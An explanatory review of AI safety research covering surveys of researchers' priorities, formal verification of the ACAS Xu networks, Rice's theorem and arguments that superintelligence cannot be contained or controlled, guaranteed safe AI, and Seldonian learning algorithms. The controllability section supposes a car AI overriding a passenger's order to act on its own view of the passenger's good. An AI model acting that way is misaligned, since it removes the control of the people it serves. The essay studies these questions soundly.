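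Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of people produce valuable evidence, but they lacked time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less. The people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so researchers may be more reluctant to study people than these results suggest.

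### How far to trust the counts

The size of the field depends heavily on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition to search twelve conferences and classified 45% of 6,442 papers as purely about safety and 46% as purely about ethics. Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on papers that appeared in both collections. They agreed with 81% of the ethics labels, but only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety met their stricter definition. Another 31% were about reliability, a category that includes much of the work on narrow systems. Someone who thinks of safety as making narrow systems dependable will therefore count much research that Silva and Oduro exclude.

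A language model also makes mistakes, so Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was important enough to a paper for it to stay in the study. The second result is weaker than it looks, because most papers passed that test and two careless readers would often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

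kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For mentions of harm, the published figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.70, which is fairly good. For the decision to keep a paper, chance agreement was about 72% and kappa was only 0.46. The 11% figure is therefore more reliable than the exact total of 2,182.

Surveys of conference papers miss work published elsewhere, however carefully the abstracts are read. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work into system cards, the long reports that accompany its models. These often include tests of dangerous capabilities, the category in which Silva and Oduro found 11 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh likewise left out most company research and the online forums where some safety researchers publish. Paper counts also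 don't show where money goes, because they give a student's side project the same weight as a year's work by a large team.

### Where researchers think the effort should go

What researchers publish may not reflect what they think is most important. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers an open question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). When the AI researchers chose from a list of harms, their top three were the same as the British public's: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

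O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. That is partly right, but no worry dominated the answers. Bias got 4.5%, privacy got 4.0%, and alignment and control, a separate category from existential risk, also got 4.0%. The answers also show only each researcher's greatest worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions an older survey in which the median machine learning researcher put a 5% probability on outcomes as bad as human extinction if AI reached human level. Someone could give that answer and still worry most about misinformation. Only about 5% of the 99,516 researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey.

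More recent answers are gloomier, though they come from specialists in AI risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their answers. When asked for their three main concerns over the next five years, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, 24% the centralisation of power and 22% disinformation. These concerns don't fit neatly into the usual division between present and future harms.

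The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They also did not ask which risks anyone knows how to reduce, so a funder can't choose what research to pay for from the ranking alone.

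In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 technical research areas from 1 to 5 on how much solving each would reduce severe harm and how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. They multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Testing for dangerous capabilities and monitoring AI agents were close behind, and machine learning theory came near the bottom.

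The winning score rests on three ratings of importance and four of tractability, so the exact order means little. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part. The definition of severe harm also decided some of the outcome in advance, because it required more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. A hiring program that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants would not qualify. Since the list concentrated on large language models, the ratings cannot show whether experts would rather work on narrow systems. They do suggest that specialists who worry about severe harm want practical measurements on existing general models, much as Anthropic does.

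Some people who lead work on existential risk would put extra resources into fields other than technical safety research. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, run by the organisers of a summit on the subject in February 2026, asked respondents to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top, and only 15% of 58 respondents chose technical safety research. Those who didn't choose it may still think it essential, because the question was about where more was needed. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, which makes the result a poor guide to the wider field.

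### Do warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Crawford and Calo complain that fears about future AI distract from systems already at work. Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of this causal claim in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

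Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

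The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such warnings distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The next table gives the change in those ratings among people who read the existential headlines, compared with people who read none.

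| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| They would be serious (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 they could expect three or four false positives even if none of the effects were real. The table gives p-values they adjusted upwards to account for this.

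Five of the six changes go against the distraction hypothesis, though only one of them is statistically clear. The sixth, a fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, is consistent with it but narrowly missed the significance threshold after adjustment. This fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, which is a good reason to doubt it. However, that experiment had no British participants, so the effect could still exist only in Britain.

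Across the groups, people also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This is compatible with polls in which many people also take extinction seriously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Respondents could agree without giving up another priority.

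The main limit of the experiments is that they measured worry, which can't show how funding is divided. A research council cannot spend the same grant twice, even if people can worry about two things at once. Participants also saw only five headlines, far less than years of news coverage, and they were not ministers, editors or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also separates worry from funding, and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

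The paper counts give a little evidence about institutions. Between 2020 and 2025, safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers that Silva and Oduro collected. Over the same period, ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 and kept a share of between 5% and 7%, although its share at the seven technical conferences fell to 4.2%. So safety research did not simply replace ethics research, but the counts cannot show how much ethics research there would have been without the growth in safety research.

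Company policy gives the complaint more support. Leading AI developers publish frameworks that commit them to extra safeguards when a model reaches certain danger levels. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most set no threshold for discrimination. Companies may leave discrimination to other policies or to the law, so this does not prove that fear of catastrophe caused the omission. But such frameworks can address discrimination. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

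## Formal proofs of safety and the theorems that limit them

The best evidence that engineers can make a narrow system safe comes from *formal verification*, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification on every input in a stated range. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas testing checks only a sample. Researchers have produced these proofs for small neural networks. Others argue, from a theorem about computer programs, that nobody will ever be able to do so for very advanced AI.

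### A proof about an aircraft's neural networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft with no pilot on board, part of the family that succeeds TCAS II. It advises the aircraft to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the system's developers first stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

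The system works from seven quantities:

- the distance to the intruder, ρ
- the direction of the intruder, θ, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, ψ, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's speed, v_own
- the intruder's speed, v_int
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, τ
- the previous advice

It can give five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

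Earlier versions of the system went through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

Each unit in these networks multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds them up with a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on. Otherwise it passes on zero. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and write it as max(0, x). Katz and colleagues turn a network of such units into constraints:

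1. For each unit, they write an equation for its sum, b, in terms of the previous layer's values.
2. They add the condition f = max(0, b), where f is the value the unit passes on.
3. They add inequalities for the situations they care about, such as an intruder within 1,800 feet.
4. They add the opposite of what they want to prove, such as "the network answers clear of conflict".

A program called a solver then searches for numbers that satisfy all the constraints at once. If it finds some, they give a counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the requirement. If it shows that none exist, the requirement holds for every input in the range.

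A network with two units shows why such proofs get difficult. Suppose the first unit computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Standard methods solve linear equations and inequalities quickly, but max is not linear. It becomes linear once the engineer assumes that a unit is on (it outputs x or −x) or off (it outputs zero). Each of the two units can be on or off, so the engineer has four cases to check.

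| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x from 0 to 1 | y = x, so at most 1 |
| Off | On | x from −1 to 0 | y = −x, so at most 1 |
| On | On | x = 0 only | y = 0 |
| Off | Off | x = 0 only | y = 0 |

Four checks therefore settle the question for infinitely many values of x. But every additional unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

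Their own method, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve linear constraints, by letting b and f be inconsistent temporarily and then repairing them. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after five repairs to that unit. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. If a unit's sum can't be positive anywhere in the range of interest, the unit must be off and needs no split. Often, splitting about 10% of the units was enough to settle the rest. On eight simple test problems with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five existing solvers solved three.

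Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the aircraft networks. One of them is that a network never answers "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In symbols, with feet, radians and feet per second as the units:

Suppose an intruding aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. Its heading differs from our own aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost directly toward us. Our aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder at 960 or faster. Under these conditions, the network's score for "clear of conflict" is higher than its score for at least one of the four turns (weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). The network advises the action with the lowest score, so it does not advise "clear of conflict".

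Here s is the score of an advisory. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the team tried it on, in just under eight hours of computing. Some of the other properties were harder to verify.

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No "clear of conflict" for a close intruder approaching head-on | 42 | Proved for all |
| A score of at most 1500 for "clear of conflict" if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
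| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in that situation | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| No strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | No answer |
| After "weak left", with the aircraft far apart in height, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

Reluplex proved the remaining five properties on every network the team checked.

The last failure in the table confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the team expected retraining to fix it. The 35 failures, by contrast, reflected the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, which the team decided was acceptable. So people who understood the system well had written a requirement they did not need, even though the system had only a handful of inputs.

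The successful proofs also don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because none of the ten properties requires it. Two aircraft 1,800 feet apart and flying at each other at the speeds in the formula would meet in under a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to help much. Proving that the advice prevents collisions would take a model of how both aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. Their solver also used rounded arithmetic to save time, and they acknowledge that this falls short of a strict guarantee.

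### Larger networks

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and an annual competition tracks their progress. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that tools had 116 seconds for each check on the ACAS Xu networks. Some of these checks originally took days. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list the same network as the largest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

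The number of parameters alone can be a misleading measure of how hard a network is to verify, because the difficulty also depends on how many inputs a proof has to cover. For the largest classifier, verifiers were asked only about small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. Another benchmark uses vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Its designers kept these networks small to give verifiers a chance. The networks have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in some large language models, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

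Verifiers themselves contain bugs. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition includes a set of problems with only false properties, so a tool that reports a proof of one almost certainly has a bug. The organisers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof about an idealised network may therefore not hold exactly for the software running on a particular chip.

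### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

Self-driving cars are hard to verify because their networks are large and because their safety requirements are hard to state formally. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "close and straight ahead" as inequalities. A camera supplies a long list of brightness values. To specify "do not hit a pedestrian", an engineer would have to define which lists show a pedestrian, including someone in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a van. Nobody knows how to write that definition, which is why engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians.

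Researchers usually prove a weaker property called *local robustness*. They take an image x that the network labels correctly and prove that the label stays the same for every image x′ that is almost identical:

If |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every brightness value i, then label(x′) = label(x).

In the vision transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. A proof for this ε rules out attacks that change the image x by no more than this. It doesn't cover the next image from the camera, which will differ from x by far more.

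Kaulen and colleagues also describe an approach that uses a second network to define the images. This generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A verifier can check that, for a whole range of distances, a third network estimates the distance correctly from the picture. The engineer can again write inequalities about a few meaningful numbers. But the proof covers only the pictures the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that real roads look like those pictures.

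Language has the same problem. One benchmark includes a small network that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers represent a question and its rephrasings as points in a 30-dimensional space and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier must prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A rephrasing that the designers didn't think of may fall outside it.

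Limiting a system to a narrow task therefore does not guarantee that its safety can be proved. ACAS Xu and a pedestrian detector are both narrow, but engineers can describe a dangerous situation in terms of ACAS Xu's inputs and not the detector's.

### Rice's theorem and superintelligence

A lack of good specifications might be temporary, but some researchers argue from the theory of computation that proving advanced AI safe is impossible in principle. One of the main results they use is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

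Rice's theorem is about the behaviour of programs, meaning the output, if any, that a program gives for each input. A property of this behaviour is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell correctly whether a program outputs the word *fire* on some input.

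1. A program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks this property.
2. Choose a program Q that has the property.
3. Take any program T and any input i. Write a new program S that first runs T on i, ignores the result, and then does whatever Q does.
4. If T stops, S behaves exactly like Q and has the property. If T never stops, S never outputs anything and lacks it.
5. The checker's answer about S therefore shows whether T stops on i. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T and i, so the checker cannot exist.

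The same argument works for any other non-trivial property. If a program that runs forever has the property, one applies the argument to the opposite property instead.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use a similar construction for harm. They imagine a checker that decides whether a program will harm people, given data about the state of the world. They describe a program that runs T on i and then harms people. This program does harm exactly when T stops, so the checker would solve Turing's problem. They assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people, could simulate any other program, and they conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it run. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

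In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses impossibility results from several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments is a paradox in which a perfectly obedient AI is ordered to disobey and violates the order whatever it does. He also argues that different kinds of control have different drawbacks. A self-driving car that follows the order "stop the car" literally may halt in the middle of a motorway, while one that acts on its own view of what is good for the passenger might drive to the gym, leaving the passenger without control.

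The paradox shows that no machine can obey every conceivable order, including contradictory ones. People rarely need that much obedience, and ordinary software already rejects invalid commands. The car example is more troubling because people really give such orders, but it describes a trade-off and does not prove that every compromise is unsafe.

### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about individual ones. For example, it is easy to see that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will stop, even though no method can decide this for every program.

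Alfonseca and colleagues unintentionally give a good example. To show how hard such questions are, they discuss *busy beavers*, very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them. In 2016 it was still unknown whether about 40 machines with only five states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved this part by studying the machines themselves.

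The theorem also applies to narrow programs. No method can decide, for every possible program that advises pilots, whether it ever orders a descent close to the ground. If this meant that nobody could prove any program safe, that would be as true of collision-avoidance software as of superintelligence. The theorem therefore cannot explain why narrow systems should be easier to make safe than general ones.

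The theorem does not apply to some kinds of program. A network like those in ACAS Xu performs a fixed number of steps and always stops, so a solver such as Reluplex can, given enough time, settle any question of the right form. A language model also performs a fixed number of steps to produce each word. An agent that writes and runs its own code is different because that code could be any program. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on both the system's generality and the decision to let it run whatever it writes.

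A designer can also choose a program that is easy to prove things about, and a cautious operator can refuse to run anything without a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment more strictly, requiring a checker to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A checker that sometimes blocks a harmless program doesn't meet their definition, but it could still keep people safe.

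They anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling, but argue that the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. They say it would be written in a language that can express any program, and would need the state of the world as its input to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. The language is not a serious obstacle. seL4, the core of an operating system, is written in C, which can express any program, and in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification. The need to deal with the whole world is a much better reason for doubt, but that doubt is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from Turing's or Rice's theorem.

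*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) responds to Alfonseca and colleagues and argues that Rice's theorem does not, in general, settle whether people can decide if a machine is intelligent, contained or moral. One reason for caution in applying the theorem is that it concerns only what a program computes, while harm also depends on who receives the output and what they do with it.

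### The engineering case against generality

Engineers make the less sweeping argument that a system can become too flexible for anyone to say what it should do. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, takes up the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's idea of the "curse of flexibility". A bridge builder is limited by the strength of steel, but software has no comparable physical limit, so developers keep adding functions, and then more software to fix the problems those functions cause, until the design exceeds what people can understand. Dobbe sees large generative models as the extreme case. Even their developers understand little of how they work, and other companies build products on them for purposes the developers know less about.

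Dobbe also argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, rules and surroundings. On this view, a model cannot be safe by itself, and "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. This is a good reason not to call a model safe before anyone knows how people will use it. But it applies to narrow models as well, since a proof about the ACAS Xu networks doesn't make an airspace safe. Dobbe's example of weather forecasting also suggests how general models might be used safely. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards outside the model would apply the same idea to general AI. Dobbe's practical advice to prefer simpler models in many safety-critical settings does not depend on the claim that safe general-purpose AI is an oxymoron.

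Relins and Birks (2026) make the case in more detail for policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. They argue that four assurances British police forces and other public services expect from AI all depend on a bounded task.

| Assurance | Narrow tool, such as a risk score | General model, such as one that summarises a case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Developers define a correct answer and count the errors | Many summaries are acceptable, and one can mislead without a false statement |
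| Bias | Analysts compare error rates between groups | Bias may lie in the wording, such as "aggressive" for one group and "distressed" for another |
| Explainability | Analysts vary the inputs and see what changes the score | The model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it produced the summary |
| Accountability | An officer weighs the score against other information | An officer may have to repeat the analysis to check it |

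The last row describes a serious problem for anyone who relies on human review. An officer who reads only the summary cannot know what it leaves out. An officer who reads the whole file can check the summary properly, but then the model has saved little time. Relins and Birks also point out that a narrow tool takes data, money and specialists to build, which forces its developers to define the task and measure mistakes. Someone using a general model can skip all of that and just write a prompt.

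But they go too far when they treat every product built on a general model as equally hard to check. Much of the difficulty comes from open-ended answers, which a general model does not always have to give. Suppose a police force uses a language model only to sort reports into five categories. It can have experienced officers label 1,000 past reports and count how often the model disagrees with them, just as it would for a narrow tool. This would give the force a meaningful estimate of the model's error rate, although an unusual report or a new version of the model could still cause trouble.

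Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general models until researchers have ways to evaluate them on specific police tasks, and they consider that research feasible. They do not claim that general models can never be made safe, and they acknowledge that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice. Their argument supports preferring narrow tools where suitable ones exist.

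### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend proof to general systems by proving things about an AI's effects, without having to understand everything inside it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Clark Barrett, one of the authors of *Reluplex*, is among them. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
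- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee may be probabilistic. In one version, a powerful AI proposes an action together with a proof, and a much simpler program carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the simple program can reject any action that lacks a valid proof.

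Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model accurately enough. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, a scientist would need a reliable model of its effects on the human body. A valid proof based on a poor model could still lead to a disaster.

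This objection is much weaker where engineers already have good models. The verification competitions include networks that plan the flow of electricity through a power grid. Their specifications are limits on things like voltage and the load on each line, set by physics and the equipment. A general AI could propose a plan for the grid, and a verifier could check it against those limits. However, this would make only that one use of the AI safe, and it depends on the task being bounded, like those that narrow systems already do well. Nobody has yet used these methods to give strong assurance about a leading general-purpose model as a whole.

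### Proofs written by AI

Cost used to be another obstacle. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and few companies would pay for that much work. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs of research-level mathematics, including problems that had been open for decades, in a form that the program Lean can check. This is very useful for guaranteed safe AI because Lean verifies every step, so people could rely on a proof from an AI they would not otherwise trust.

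AI can also write the verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck came second among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Two people at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A verifier written this quickly may contain unnoticed mistakes. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that no counterexample exists is much harder to confirm. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want the competition eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

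Some proofs may remain too long for any AI to write. The number of cases a proof must check can double with each unit in a network, and most experts believe that some true statements about such networks have no short proof. Designers can reduce this problem by training networks that are easier to verify, so proofs that take less work to produce should still let engineers offer guarantees for more systems.

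Lean cannot check whether a specification describes what people want, though. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so Lean would accept the proof. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. This mistake is easy to spot because the specification is one sentence long. A specification for a household robot would have to define injury, consent and property, and its world model would have to describe homes and the people in them. Few people could read both and be confident that nothing was missing.

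AI can also help with this by suggesting requirements and looking for behaviour that meets them but seems wrong. The counterexamples for ACAS Xu were useful in this way. But when 35 networks failed a requirement, someone who understood aircraft still had to decide whether to change the networks or the requirement.

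## Learning algorithms with a statistical guarantee against specified harms

Formal verification works when engineers can describe a dangerous situation in terms of a program's inputs. Often they can't, but someone can still recognise harm after it has happened. A doctor may not know which settings of an insulin calculator are dangerous for a particular patient, but can see from a day's readings that the patient's blood sugar fell too low. If people can score harm this way, engineers can use statistics to limit the probability that a learning algorithm produces a harmful model.

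In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues set out a general method for designing learning algorithms with a statistical guarantee against specified harms. They call these algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

### What the guarantee means

An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the model that does best on one objective, such as accuracy. An engineer who wants to discourage some harm can add a penalty to the objective, but then has to guess how heavy the penalty should be. A Seldonian algorithm instead treats the limit on harm as a separate requirement:

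Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

- D is the training data, which the method treats as a random sample.
- a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the model it produces from the data.
- g measures undesirable behaviour. The user chooses it so that any value above zero is unacceptable. To cap a model's average harm at 0.10, for example, g is the model's true average harm minus 0.10.
- δ (delta) is the highest probability of an unacceptable model that the user will tolerate.
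- Pr means "the probability that".

With δ at 0.05, the formula requires the algorithm to produce acceptable results at least 95% of the time, where only the data varies from one run to the next. The 95% describes the algorithm rather than any particular model, since a given model either exceeds the limit or doesn't. If many companies each collected their own data and ran the algorithm, at most about 5% of them would end up with an unacceptable model.

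That 5% is a share of all runs, including those in which the algorithm returns no model. Suppose a task is so hard that every model the algorithm considers is unacceptable. The algorithm could still return one of them in up to 5% of runs. A user who has received a model therefore can't conclude that it has a 95% chance of being acceptable.

UMass' *AI Safety*, a website by the method's developers, explains that an algorithm with δ set to zero, as users might prefer, could never act because it would need certainty.

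### How the algorithm chooses a model or returns none

1. *Data split.* The algorithm divides the data into two parts. In the version that Thomas and colleagues built for predicting numbers, 20% is for choosing a model and 80% is for testing it.
2. *Candidate selection.* Using only the first part, the algorithm looks for a model that does well on the main objective and is also likely to pass the coming test. One version doubles the margin for error at this stage, so that it doesn't pick a model that would only just pass.
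3. *Safety test.* Using only the second part, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the candidate's g that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. *Output.* If the upper limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a model chosen for doing well on certain data tends to look better on that data than it really is. Trying several candidates on the test data causes a similar problem. If an engineer tested 20 bad models and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 100% (20 × 5%), so the test would no longer guarantee any protection.

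The algorithm may return no solution because it has too little data or no model can meet the requirement. This is acceptable if people can carry on with what they were doing before. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit cases where someone has to make a new decision anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has 2,500 past cases and scores harm from 0 to 1. It wants a model whose average harm is at most 0.10, and it sets δ at 0.05. It uses 500 cases to choose a candidate and holds out the other 2,000 for the safety test.

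The test can use *Hoeffding's inequality*, a theorem about averages of independent measurements that stay within a known range. It gives a margin to add to the observed average:

margin = range × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ (2m))

Here m is the number of held-out cases and ln is the natural logarithm. The range is 1, so the margin is √(ln 20 ÷ 4,000), or about 0.027.

| Held-out cases | Observed average harm | Margin | Upper limit | Result |
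|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.027 | 0.097 | Pass |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.027 | 0.107 | No solution found |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.087 | 0.157 | No solution found |

The guarantee follows from the size of the margin. A model whose true average harm is above 0.10 can pass only if its average on the 2,000 cases is at least 0.027 below the true average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most 5%.

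With 200 cases, a model would need an observed average of about 0.013 or less to pass. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, which is one reason it takes so much data to put a bound on rare accidents.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any pattern of harm within the range, so it is often far too cautious. If each case is either harmful or harmless, and a model harms just over 10% of people, its real chance of passing with 2,000 cases is below 1 in 10,000.

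*Student's t-test*, a standard statistical method, gives a smaller margin by using the spread of the observed scores. A model that harmed 8% of the 2,000 people would have a margin of about 0.01 and would pass. But the t-test assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, which is usually only roughly true, and it can be badly wrong with small samples. If the company tests a model on only 20 cases and none shows any harm, the scores have no spread, so the margin is zero and the model passes. Yet a model that harms 11% of people would show no harm in 20 cases almost 10% of the time (0.89 to the power of 20), which is twice the promised failure rate.

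Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*, and warn that users might not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes. They use these algorithms anyway because the strict version can need an impractical amount of data. On invented data about job applicants, the strict version needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not. The t-test version needed about 10,000 and still kept its failure rate below 5%.

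### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. The task was to use students' scores on nine entrance exams to predict their average grades, on a scale from 0 to 4, in their first three semesters at university. A university might use such predictions to filter applications.

On average, three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap between the two average errors was 0.27 or 0.28 grade points, depending on the method. The researchers set a limit of 0.05 on this gap, with δ at 0.05. Three Seldonian versions had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

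An ordinary penalty could also reduce the gap, but the result depended heavily on its weight. The gap was 0.04 with a weight of 1 and 0.26 with a weight of 0.1. The Seldonian algorithm's advantage is that the user sets the limit directly and doesn't have to find the right weight.

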